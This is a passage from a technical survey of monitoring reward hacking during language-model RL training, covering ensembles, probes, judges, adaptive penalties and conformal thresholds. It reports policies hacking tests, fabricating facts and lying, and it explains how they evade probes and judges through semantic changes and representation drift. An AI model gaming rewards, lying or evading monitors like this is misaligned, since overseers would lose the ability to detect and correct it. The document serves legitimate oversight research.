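*r̃* = −β × log[(e^(−*r*₁/β) + … + e^(−*r*_K/β)) / *K*]

Three common ways of combining an ensemble follow from this formula. When β is very large, any change of weights costs too much and *r̃* is the mean score. When β is close to zero, the term with the lowest score dominates the sum and *r̃* is the minimum, known as the worst-case rule. In between, replacing e^(−*r*/β) with 1 − *r*/β + *r*²/(2β²) and expanding the logarithm to the same order gives:

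*r̃* ≈ mean − variance / (2β)

This is the variance-penalized rule. It is exact if the scores are normally distributed. Otherwise, it is an approximation that works best when β is large.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the sample variance is 0.71.

| β | Exact value | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.60 |
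| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −1.18 |
| Close to 0 | −1.00 | No lower limit |

At β = 0.2, the approximation gives a reward below every model's score in the ensemble, and no weighted average of those scores could be that low. (The sample variance divides by *K* − 1. Dividing by *K* would give a reward of −1.00, equal to the lowest score.) The scores in this example form two clusters, so a normal distribution describes them badly.

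Pessimism is a choice, not a mathematical requirement. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with the signs reversed, in which disagreement raises the reward. They prefer the pessimistic version because training pushes a policy toward high scores, including those a reward model gives by mistake.

### What ensembles catch and what they miss

The three rules come from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). Overoptimization occurs when the reward model's scores keep rising while the real quality of the outputs falls. To measure it, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained ensembles of five much smaller ones on its preferences. In some tests they also reversed a quarter of the preferences to imitate disagreement between human raters.

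They first used the ensembles for best-of-n selection, which samples *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean score eventually made the answers worse, but the two pessimistic rules avoided this.

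In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules prevented overoptimization when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which reduced the policy's final quality. The variance-penalized rule also kept the policy to outputs on which the reward models agreed. With noisy labels, the variance between the models' scores grew by about 20% during training, while under the mean rule it grew to about 2.5 times its starting value.

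The derivation by Hahami and colleagues suggests multiplying the variance by 1/(2β), where β is also the weight of the KL penalty. At a KL weight of 0.01, that multiplier would be 50, but Coste and colleagues report good results with multipliers of 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues allow a separate β for each purpose and suggest that hand-picked multipliers may compensate for poorly calibrated disagreement. An ensemble of five also estimates the variance only roughly, with a typical error of about 71%.

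Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They compared ensembles whose members shared their initial pretraining with ensembles whose members were each pretrained separately. Summaries that a single reward model chose from a set of candidates beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for those with separate pretraining. These figures are for the mean rule, which was usually the best or close to it, while the worst-case rule was generally inferior.

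Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. In one set of human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length. If all ten models score a needless list 1, the variance is zero and every rule in the table gives a reward of 1. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the members can be wrong in the same direction.

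Measuring how unusual an output is can catch errors that all the overseers share. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) considers a penalty based on the reward model's internal features. The penalty compares an output's features with their average on outputs from the policy before reinforcement learning, and scales the difference by how much each feature normally varies. An answer made up entirely of lists could then lose reward even if every reward model scored it highly. But an original, correct solution could also be penalized, because it may be just as unusual.

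*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states that, for such a penalty to work in best-of-n selection, the uncertainty estimate should be small for typical answers and large for untypical ones. The reduced reward then stays close to the true quality of good answers and doesn't exceed the true quality of tricks. The paper gets its estimate from a network trained only on school mathematics problems, and also tests it on harder mathematics and unrelated tasks.

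*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards when models disagree or when human raters do. It reports 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, the most striking recent figure, but in small grid worlds, a much simpler setting that provides weak evidence about language models. Model disagreement and rater disagreement also justify different amounts of caution. If raters are evenly split over an answer, its average rating already reflects the split, so a further discount adds a preference for safe choices and doesn't correct an error.

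### A penalty that adjusts to its own failures

All of these methods need a weight that sets how much doubt should cost. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it continuously from results. Their method chooses between an agent's possible actions while the agent is in use, and it doesn't train the agent. It also measures a different kind of disagreement, the distance between the overseers' scores for an action *a* and their scores for a safe default *a*₀:

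penalty(*a*) = |q₁(*a*) − q₁(*a*₀)| + … + |q_N(*a*) − q_N(*a*₀)|

The system picks the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty, where the agent supplies the usefulness score. It then checks whether the action caused a violation and updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η × (violation − α)

Here violation is 1 or 0, α is the target violation rate and η sets the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, each violation raises λ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe actions to offset one violation, so the long-run rate settles at or below 1 in 20. The proof makes no assumptions about where the cases come from, but it requires that the default never causes a violation and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default.

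The researchers tested the method on 300 software problems. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the quickest one served as the safe default. About half the time, the most thorough patch contained a security flaw that the researchers had told the agent to insert. Ten calls to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch. Always using the default solved 12.0% of the problems and introduced no flaws, while always using the thorough patch solved 29.0% but introduced flaws in 55.0% of cases. The last column below shows the calculated share of problems that a random mix of those two policies would solve at the same rate of flaws.

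| Target rate | Flawed patches used | Problems solved | Solved by a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |

The controller came close to its targets, but its update rule would push the rate towards the target even if the overseers' scores were nearly worthless. The scores' contribution can be seen in the number of problems solved, which is about one to four more out of 300 than with a random mix. This advantage may be small because the penalty uses absolute differences, so a patch that the overseers rate above the default is penalised as much as one that they rate equally far below it.

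Results were better in a text adventure game with moral choices. With a 15% target, the agent had a violation rate of 12.7% and scored 55.5 points, compared with 21.5% and 54.0 points without the penalty. A random mix with the always-safe policy would score about 46 points at a 12.7% violation rate, though scores varied by around 8 points between runs.

Overman and Bayati also compared the graded penalty with a majority vote whose threshold adjusted to the same target. The two had similar violation rates while conditions were stable. When the share of flawed patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, the vote's violation rate rose well above the target, while the graded penalty's stayed within about 2 percentage points of it. Both methods depend on finding out afterwards which actions caused harm. The guarantee still holds when that feedback has random errors and limited delays, but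 it covers only the average violation rate, so it offers little protection against a rare disaster that would be unacceptable even once.

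## Three ways of using a monitor, compared in one experiment

The arithmetic of hedged penalties assumes a fixed set of outputs, but a policy in training changes its outputs in response to the penalty. In November 2026, Wong and colleagues reported a direct comparison of hard and soft treatment under these conditions. They trained a small language model on tasks with known loopholes and used the same monitors in three ways: to impose a fixed penalty, to impose a penalty proportional to the score, and to screen rollouts out of the update. (An earlier version of the coding task appeared in their December 2025 blog post.)

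### Tasks, monitors and treatments

The policy was Qwen3-4B, which answered without writing out any reasoning first. In each task it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw, a behavior called reward hacking.

| Task | Intended behaviour | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve a programming problem, for 3 points plus 0.5 if the code compiles | The policy can replace the function that runs the tests |
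| Medical chat | Agree with a physician's answer, for 1 point | Agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion earns 0.5 |
| Biography | Write a detailed, accurate and readable paragraph | Detail counts double, so inventing facts pays |

The researchers trained with GRPO and ran every setting with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data. They classified a coding run as hacked if hacks came to outnumber correct answers, and as degenerate if the share of correct answers fell below about 6%, half the untrained model's rate. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the standard coding problems ended in hacking.

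One monitor was an activation probe, trained on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. The other was a judge, Qwen3 235B.

The thresholded penalty subtracted a fixed amount from the reward of each flagged rollout, normally the 3 points given for a correct solution. The progressive penalty subtracted an amount from every rollout's reward in proportion to its monitor score. For the judge, the researchers rescaled the scores so that a rollout exactly at the threshold received half the full penalty. Screening excluded flagged rollouts from both the group calculation and the policy update, although the KL penalty still applied to them.

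The researchers set the probe's thresholds on its own validation data. Its false positive rates on coding outputs turned out to be quite different.

| Intended false positive rate | Threshold | Hacks flagged | Other outputs flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 0.48 |

For this probe, the middle band of scores, between 0.29 and 0.85, contained 75% of the hacks and 39% of the other outputs.

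### Why the simple designs failed

Wong and colleagues first used each monitor with a thresholded penalty and an intended false positive rate of 5%. Most runs still ended in hacking. On problems without the loophole, policies trained against the judge did slightly better than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe did slightly worse.

The researchers also simulated monitors by reversing a share of the true labels at random. A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy did as well as or better than the probe (76% accurate before training) and the judge (86%). The signal gap J doesn't explain this either, because reversing 30% of labels gives a J of 0.4, about the same as the probe's 0.41 and well below the judge's 0.64. The difference is that the real monitors made systematic errors, which a policy can exploit.

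But evasion isn't the whole explanation, because the penalty may have been too small to begin with. Let *s* be the share of problems that the policy solves when it tries honestly. The average rewards are then:

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3*s* − 3 × FPR

hack: 3.5 − 3 × TPR

An honest attempt therefore earns more reward than a hack only if J is greater than 1 − *s*. The policy solved about 35% of problems when hacking began to rise sharply, so J had to exceed 0.65. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy has a J of 0.8, which gives 1.25 points for an honest attempt and 0.8 for a hack, the same figures that Wong and colleagues report. The probe's J was well below 0.65 and the judge's was just below it, even before the policy had learned to evade them. GRPO also compares answers to the same problem, so the average solve rate understates the difficulty. On a problem that the policy never solves, even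 a perfect monitor would only reduce the reward for a hack to that of an honest failure.

The same calculation may explain why easier problems helped. On a training set where the untrained model solved 49% of problems instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling these runs from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking instead of just delaying it.

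### Two ways to evade a probe

A policy can evade a probe by changing its text or by changing its internal states. In semantic evasion, it writes hacks that the probe would have missed even before training. In representation evasion, its internal states change so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. The researchers measured this second effect as representation drift:

drift = score from the trained policy's states − score from the untrained model's states

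With a drift of −0.3, a hack that would have scored 0.6 scores 0.3, which is below a threshold of 0.48, so it passes. When the policy learned to hack despite the original probe's penalty, it used semantic evasion first, and drift began only after hacking had become common. The drift was strongest in the layer the probe read. The researchers never used the probe's internal workings to calculate the policy's updates, so the penalty alone was enough to cause drift.

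A probe trained on hacks from three unmonitored coding runs suppressed hacking but didn't reliably prevent drift. When the researchers repeated those runs with the same seeds and a penalty from this probe, they found no hacking outbreaks and no drift. With seven new seeds, the penalty still suppressed hacking, but average drift was −0.32, similar to the −0.24 for the original probe. Changing the order of the training data was enough to bring the drift back.

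Judges don't read internal states, so the policy could evade them only through its text, which it did mainly by presenting hacks as legitimate. In three runs, the accuracy of the Qwen3 235B judge fell by 43%. Three other judges, which had played no part in that training, lost 30% to 34% on the same outputs. If this is typical, deferring unclear cases from one language model to another may help less during training than the models' accuracy beforehand suggests.

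Stronger judges worked better in training, though the test before training didn't predict this. GLM 5.1, a more capable model, had a J of 0.63 on that test, almost the same as Qwen3 235B's. But policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring improved the results for Qwen3 235B but worsened them for GLM 5.1.

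### More signal suppresses hacking but increases drift

To compare different designs, Wong and colleagues defined monitor reward dominance as the size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward, averaged over the first 20 steps:

dominance = average of |penalty| / (|format reward| + |correctness reward|)

The format reward is 0.5 points for code that compiles. Hacking has hardly begun in these steps, so nearly all the penalties in this measure fall on honest outputs. A high value therefore indicates that the monitor interferes heavily with ordinary learning, as well as that it will punish hacks heavily later.

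The researchers varied dominance by changing the type of penalty, the threshold and the weight, which they set at 0.5, 1 or 2 times the correctness reward. Settings with higher dominance had fewer runs that hacked or degenerated (correlation −0.65). For probes, higher dominance was weakly associated with more negative drift (correlation −0.24). The evidence that a stronger signal suppresses hacking is therefore much firmer than the evidence that it causes evasion. The judge's dominance never exceeded 0.15, so the researchers couldn't study the relationship in detail for the judge.

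Low weights and high thresholds failed even without evasion, because hacking still earned more reward than honest attempts despite the occasional penalty. With a weight of *w* and a solve rate of *s*, an honest attempt earns more only if *w* × J is greater than 1 − *s*. At half weight and a 35% solve rate, J would have to exceed 1.3, but its maximum is 1.

### Why the proportional penalty pressed harder

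The progressive penalty, which grows with the evidence, carried the most signal in this experiment, even though it sounds milder than a fixed one. It lowers the reward for nearly every rollout, while a thresholded penalty leaves most unchanged. Judging roughly from the probe's error rates on the coding test set, the thresholded penalty would deduct an average of 0.29 points (0.096 × 3) from honest outputs. The progressive penalty would deduct an average of at least 0.41, counting every output at the lower edge of its score range.

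The effect is clearest when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose four honest failures have probe scores of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.03.

| Probe score | Advantage with a threshold of 0.48 | Advantage with the progressive penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | −1.23 |
| 0.30 | 0 | −0.49 |
| 0.20 | 0 | +0.24 |
| 0.03 | 0 | +1.48 |

With the threshold, the probe flags none of the four answers, so the policy learns nothing from the group. With the progressive penalty, the policy learns to write whatever the probe scores lowest, even though all four answers are equally wrong. Reducing the penalty's weight wouldn't help in this group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the reduction.

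The weight does matter when some answers are right. At double weight, a correct answer with a probe score of 0.5 earns 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 points, the same as a wrong answer with a score of zero. Four of the ten runs with this setting degenerated. In those runs, the policy shifted away from correct answers and mostly wrote short, valid code that didn't attempt the problem, because such code earned the 0.5 points for compiling and incurred almost no penalty. Average drift in the probe runs that degenerated was −0.62, the largest in the study. Degeneration was otherwise rare, with 12 cases in 670 runs, including two that researchers traced to a different reward scheme.

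These results don't refute the theoretical case for proportional penalties, which requires the score to equal the probability that an output is bad. Early in training almost no outputs were hacks, so accurate probabilities would have been close to zero and the penalties negligible, but the probe's scores were far too high.

A more accurate detector seems to make strong proportional penalties safer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems over several turns, with this reward:

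reward = 1 if the visible tests pass, otherwise 0, minus λ × detector score

Without a penalty, 82–91% of the passing solutions cheated. With λ at 2 or 10, the share fell to 1–5%, and honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. Weak penalties were much less effective, because a cheating solution with a detector score of 1 gets a reward of 1 − λ, while an honest failure with a score of zero gets nothing. At λ = 1, 30% of passing solutions still cheated after 120 steps, although cheating disappeared in longer runs. At λ = 0.5, the share was 81%, almost the same as with no penalty.

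Jiang and colleagues trained their detectors on the same model's attempts at similar problems, and those detectors scored a cheating solution above an honest one for the same problem about 98% of the time. Wong and colleagues' probe did so about 84% of the time, but the two solutions could come from different problems. If nearly all honest outputs score close to zero, a proportional penalty barely affects them, however large its weight. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two experiments also differ in other ways, including model size and length of training.

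### What screening prevents

Screening eliminated representation drift in the probe runs, probably because it never pushes the policy away from flagged outputs or rewards lower probe scores among the rest. But some runs still ended in hacking through semantic evasion, since hacks that the probe missed kept their full reward. Screening brought no benefit when the monitor was a judge. Ward and colleagues likewise argue that neither penalties nor filtering is enough when a monitor's errors are systematic.

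More surprisingly, four of ten runs ended in hacking when the researchers screened with perfect labels. They counted an output as a hack only if it replaced the test function, passed its own tests and failed the real ones. Failed attempts at the hack therefore stayed in training, as did correct solutions that also replaced the test function. These correct solutions earned full reward, so the policy learned to replace the function more and more often. Screening removed the true hacks that resulted, so the policy was never penalized for them. A penalty would have given the policy some training signal against replacing the function.

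The labels matched the chosen definition perfectly, but the definition was too narrow. Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem when training detectors. On problems with editable tests, they labelled solutions either by whether the solution attempted to cheat or by whether the cheating succeeded. Detectors trained on attempts scored an attempted cheat above an honest solution 96% to nearly 100% of the time. Detectors trained on success did so only 13% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference was much smaller on problems where the policy couldn't edit the tests.

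Another option is to screen outputs by what the policy would learn from them. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested this with agents in simple grid worlds and simulated robots. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent forecasts the outcome of a short period of training with and without it. The agent discards the experience if training with it leads to a worse outcome according to its current value estimates. The agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But they needed initial data free of hacks, and forecasting two training paths for each suspect case would take a lot of compute with a language model.

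Running the probe on a frozen copy of the policy avoids drift more directly. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) used a probe to detect padding, meaning reasoning that continues after the model could already give the right answer. The probe read the frozen copy's states as it processed the policy's text, so changes in the policy's own states couldn't affect the score. Flagged rollouts got zero reward and no direct update. On a set of programming problems, the share of answers that the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%, and in an audit after training the probe still separated padding from other reasoning perfectly. As rated by a separate judge without access to the probe's scores, the share of answers free of padding rose from 49% to 73%.

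Scoring rollouts with the frozen copy takes extra computation. In one measurement, scoring a rollout took about 60% as long as a comparable training update. Wong and colleagues read the policy's current states instead, which they consider more realistic for large training runs. A frozen copy also can't prevent semantic evasion, because the policy still controls the text.

### A run with no hacking and a weaker probe

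One run shows that a lack of hacking doesn't mean a monitor still works. The researchers used the probe as a penalty with its lowest threshold, 0.29. The policy never hacked, so every flag was wrong. The probe flagged about 60% of rollouts at first but almost none by step 400.

Drift had reached about −0.2, even though the probe seemed far more accurate on the training outputs. The probe caught 89% of hacks from earlier runs before training, but only 48% afterwards. The policy had learned to avoid false alarms on honest code, and this also hid many hacks from the probe. If the policy had discovered the loophole later, the probe would have caught only about half of its hacks.

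Developers would have to measure drift directly or test the probe on known hacks during training to detect the problem, because neither the outputs nor the flag rate would have revealed it. This was a single run, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

### Designs that worked in the other tasks

For the medical and biography tasks, Wong and colleagues combined the changes that had looked promising in coding. They lowered the thresholds, replaced some hard prompts with easier ones, switched the probes from penalties to screening, and used more capable judges. The table shows the change in the hacking rate compared with no monitor.

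| Task | Monitor | Simple design | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biography | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, both combined designs reduced hacking to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge. The probe worked despite being a poor classifier. At its original threshold, it caught 18% of hacks and flagged 10% of other outputs, for a J of 0.08. At the lower threshold, it caught 75% and flagged 48%, for a J of 0.27. Screening at the lower threshold discards nearly half of the good outputs, but the policy evidently learned enough from the rest.

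In the biography task, using a judge eliminated the hacking, but only with both the lower threshold and the stronger judge. Reference material supported 32% of the claims in the resulting biographies, up from 11% without a monitor but below the 49% for policies trained without the loophole. The probe did poorly because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training, compared with 68% on its test data. Easier prompts and screening made the probe's results slightly worse, so not all the lessons from the coding task applied.

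The successful designs lowered the threshold, which treats much of the middle band as bad, and then either penalized or dropped everything above it. None relied on a proportional penalty. In the abstract of an earlier version, Wong and colleagues reported cutting hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The November paper claims only that some designs brought hacking down to its level before training, and it adds that no method fully prevented it without affecting performance.

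### What the experiment didn't test

All the results come from one small model that didn't reason before answering, and a larger model might find subtler ways to evade a monitor. The researchers also knew every loophole in advance, so they could measure hacking exactly and set the judge's threshold with labelled examples from the same tasks. Developers usually can't do this for a hack that nobody has discovered.

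The study didn't test deferral, since no flagged output went to a second judge. It also never treated the middle band of scores separately. A developer could, for example, penalize coding outputs with a probe score above 0.85 and screen those between 0.29 and 0.85. On the test data, this would penalize 13% of hacks and fewer than 1% of other outputs. It would drop another 75% of hacks, along with 39% of other outputs, and leave 12% of hacks with their full reward. Compared with screening everything above 0.29, this would give the policy some negative signal about hacking. But even a rare penalty creates pressure toward lower probe scores, so it might also bring back some of the drift that screening prevented.

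## When training changes what the scores mean

A developer who sets a middle band before training chooses its edges based on the policy's outputs at that point. Training then changes those outputs, so a score of 0.4 may no longer mean the same thing.

### How calibration drifts

Scores can lose their calibration even if the policy learns nothing about the overseer. In the invented example, 40% of bad outputs and 6.7% of good ones fall in the middle band. If those rates stay the same while training changes how often the policy misbehaves, the share of middle-band outputs that are bad also changes.

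| Bad outputs overall | Share bad in the middle band |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 86% |

A penalty of 0.4 in the band becomes far too harsh if the policy improves and far too mild if it gets worse. Evasion, such as the drift in probe-monitored training, makes this worse because it also changes the two rates.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration during training. Their judge estimated the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem was correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then froze it and used its scores as rewards to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Over 25,600 training answers, the average gap between its scores and actual accuracy was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for an ordinary judge built on the same base model.

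The result was different when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. The judge's scores averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that it accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout, so the policy probably hadn't learned to fool it. The harder problems were enough to make its scores too high. They suggest recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled hard answers. They didn't try this during training, but on a fixed set of programming answers, 100 new labels cut the judge's calibration error from 14.2 points to 9.0.

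### Adaptive conformal inference

SCOPE's error guarantee requires exchangeable cases. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed this assumption by adjusting the threshold after every case. They tested their method on stock prices and election results. Applied to an overseer, it would work like this:

1. For each possible label, "good" or "bad", calculate how poorly it fits the overseer's score. One simple measure is 1 minus the probability that the overseer gives the label.
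2. Set a cutoff that the true labels of a share 1 − α_t of recent cases would have met.
3. Keep every label that meets the cutoff. If one label remains, it is the verdict. If both remain, the case is in the middle band.
4. Find out the true label. The error, err_t, is 1 if step 3 ruled that label out and 0 otherwise.
5. Update the error allowance:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and the paper's step size of 0.005, an error lowers the allowance by 0.0045 and widens the band, while a case without an error raises the allowance by 0.0005 and narrows the band. Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty follows the same kind of rule.

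After *T* cases, the average error rate differs from the target by at most:

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (*T*γ)

If the allowance starts at 0.1, this limit is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000. The proof makes no assumptions about where the cases come from, so the limit holds even if a policy responds to the overseer.

But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the error rate can be much higher at a particular moment or on a particular kind of output. The method also counts all errors equally. If 10% of outputs are bad, an overseer that passes everything meets a 10% target exactly, even though its J is zero. An undecided case never counts as an error, because both labels remain possible.

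Step 4 is the main obstacle in training, since a developer who knew every true label wouldn't need an overseer. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) handles missing labels by dividing the step size by the probability of seeing a label. If a developer labels a random 5% of cases, each observed error lowers the allowance by 0.09 instead of 0.0045. These larger steps would make the band swing widely unless the developer chose a smaller γ, which would slow adjustment.

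Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, consider systems that either give a verdict on a case or request its true label, but never both, such as a probe that decides most cases and sends the rest to a person. Their method requests labels at random for about 1/∛*T* of *T* cases, or 1% of a million. They prove that choosing which cases to label more cleverly can't improve the worst-case guarantee. However, the guarantee assumes a fixed sequence of cases, so it doesn't cover a policy that adapts to the verdicts.

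### Guarantees when the cases respond

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies predictors that change the data they are later applied to. The sensitivity *L* limits how far the distribution of cases can shift for a given change in the predictor. If *L* is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both a chosen error rate and informative predictions in every such environment. Below 1, the amount of data required grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − *L*)², so it is about 4 times as large at *L* = 0.5 as at *L* = 0, and about 100 times as large at *L* = 0.9.

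In the paper's example of a bank setting a credit threshold, *L* is larger when many applicants have scores near the threshold, because a small adjustment then changes many decisions. Outputs could cluster near the edge of a middle band in the same way. But the experiments use simulations and credit data, so they don't show how large *L* is for a language model in training.

One response is to change thresholds slowly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start with the safest threshold and relax it in steps. Each new threshold has to meet this condition on the latest labelled sample:

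measured error + margin for sampling error + margin for the response ≤ target

The last margin grows with the size of the step, and the developer collects new labels before taking another step. The method requires an upper estimate of how strongly the cases will respond, and a developer may not have one.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) restrict the policy instead. They start with labelled outputs from a safe policy and limit how much more likely the new policy can make any output than the safe policy does. To estimate the new policy's risk, they reweight the old outputs, so an output that the new policy makes five times as likely counts five times as much. The restriction applies when the policy is in use, not during training.

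Reweighting may work poorly for long texts, because a new policy often writes things that the old one almost never would. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to rank five language-model policies by quality. Two reweighting methods ordered pairs of policies correctly only 38% and 47% of the time. Scoring new outputs with a judge calibrated on a small labelled sample ordered them correctly 94% of the time. If a developer's policy has changed a lot, new labels will probably help more than elaborate corrections to old ones.

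### The incentive to look unclear

The treatment of the band can itself push outputs into it. Suppose misconduct in the middle band earns *g* more reward than honest work. If the overseer passes everything in the band, training favours misconduct that looks unclear. A developer can counter this by auditing a random share *a* of the band. If the reviewer detects misconduct with probability *q*, and each detection reduces the reward by *P*, the average gain from misconduct is:

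*g* − *a* × *q* × *P*

Deterrence therefore requires *a* × *q* × *P* to be greater than *g*. With *g* = 1, *P* = 3 and *q* = 0.9, the developer has to audit more than 1/2.7, or about 37%, of the band.

This compares misconduct with clearly honest work, which never falls in the band. Honest work that looks unclear can also lose reward. If the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of such work, the audit rate must exceed 1/(0.8 × 3), or about 42%, for misconduct to earn less than it does.

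Limited review capacity can make deterrence fail suddenly. Forty reviews cover 40% of the hypothetical band of 100 outputs, which is just enough to stop misconduct from raising expected reward. If the band grows to 120 outputs, the same forty reviews cover only 33%, and misconduct raises expected reward again. Training then pushes more outputs into the band, which lowers the audit rate further.

Standard GRPO's normalization can cancel much of an increase in the penalty, so raising *P* to 30 may not lower the required audit rate to the calculated 3.7%.

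The table compares audits with the alternatives, using the same values and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. It shows the average reward relative to clearly honest work, counting dropped outputs as zero.

| Treatment of the band | Unclear misconduct | Unclear honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | +1 | 0 |
| Audit half, pass the rest | −0.35 | −0.15 |
| Drop everything | 0 | 0 |
| Audit 5%, drop the rest | −0.085 | −0.015 |
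| Hedged penalty of 0.4 × 3 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

Dropping the ambiguous band from training removes the direct reward for unclear misconduct and requires no audits, but the policy also learns nothing from the honest outputs in that band. If the developer audits a few of the band's outputs and drops the rest, misconduct loses reward on average at any audit rate, because the unaudited cases no longer earn anything. The signal is weak at a 5% audit rate, so the policy might learn from it slowly.

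The hedged penalty also deters misconduct without a reviewer, but honest work in the band loses even more. It also fails if the misconduct scores low enough. With a penalty of 3 times the score, the gain from misconduct exceeds the penalty when the score is below one-third, which is still inside the band.

Research on strategic applicants supports the idea that an undecided case should earn nothing. In *When In Doubt, Abstain*, Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) model applicants who can disguise themselves with effort and who benefit only from a definite acceptance. When there is a band of undecided scores, unqualified applicants have to fake a much better score, which can take more effort than acceptance is worth. Some qualified applicants near the boundary also have to spend effort to look better. In the simulations of *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*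 (2026), applicants who never improved rose furthest under the abstention rule that was most tolerant near the boundary.

### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested a similar incentive on language models. A truthful answer received a reward of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. In the terms used above, *g* is 1 and *P* is 3.

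Their dataset had about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They used 5% of it to train a lie detector, an activation probe on Llama-3.1-8B. For the rest, they simulated people who usually preferred the lie unless the detector had flagged it. They then used the same preferences to train some policies with DPO and others with GRPO and a reward model.

If the detector missed lies at random, lying would get less reward on average than telling the truth whenever the detector's recall (true positive rate) exceeded one-third. But when recall was below about 70–75%, more than 85% of the GRPO policies' answers were lies. By trying many answers, GRPO could find the kinds of lies the detector missed, so the detector's average recall no longer reflected how often it caught the policy's lies.

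| Training method | Detector recall | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

DPO policies lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic levels of recall. DPO doesn't generate answers during training, so the policies had little opportunity to learn what the detector missed. Lying increased gradually as recall fell, roughly in line with how often the simulated people preferred lies.

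The strength of KL regularization mattered much more when the detector's recall was about 68% than when it was about 91%. At the lower recall, GRPO policies with a KL weight below 0.05 gave undetected lies about 90% of the time, while larger weights brought lying down towards zero. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models could use such strong regularization, because current training methods for reasoning models use ever smaller weights.

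Many of the lies also fell in what was effectively a middle band. When the researchers trained a GRPO policy against the detector with 57% recall, nearly all the policy's answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold could have caught many of these lies, but with more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave also calculated what random checks would achieve with the same number of expensive labels. A detector with 80% recall would use 54,600 labels for 120,000 answers, enough to check 45.5% of them at random. With random checks, a lie would earn an average of 2 − 3 × 0.455, or 0.64, which is less than the truth earns. (The paper gives −0.29, which doesn't match its formula.) Random checks would therefore favour honesty too, and a policy can't learn which answers they will miss. Cundy and Gleave see a clear advantage for the detector only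 when lies are rarer.

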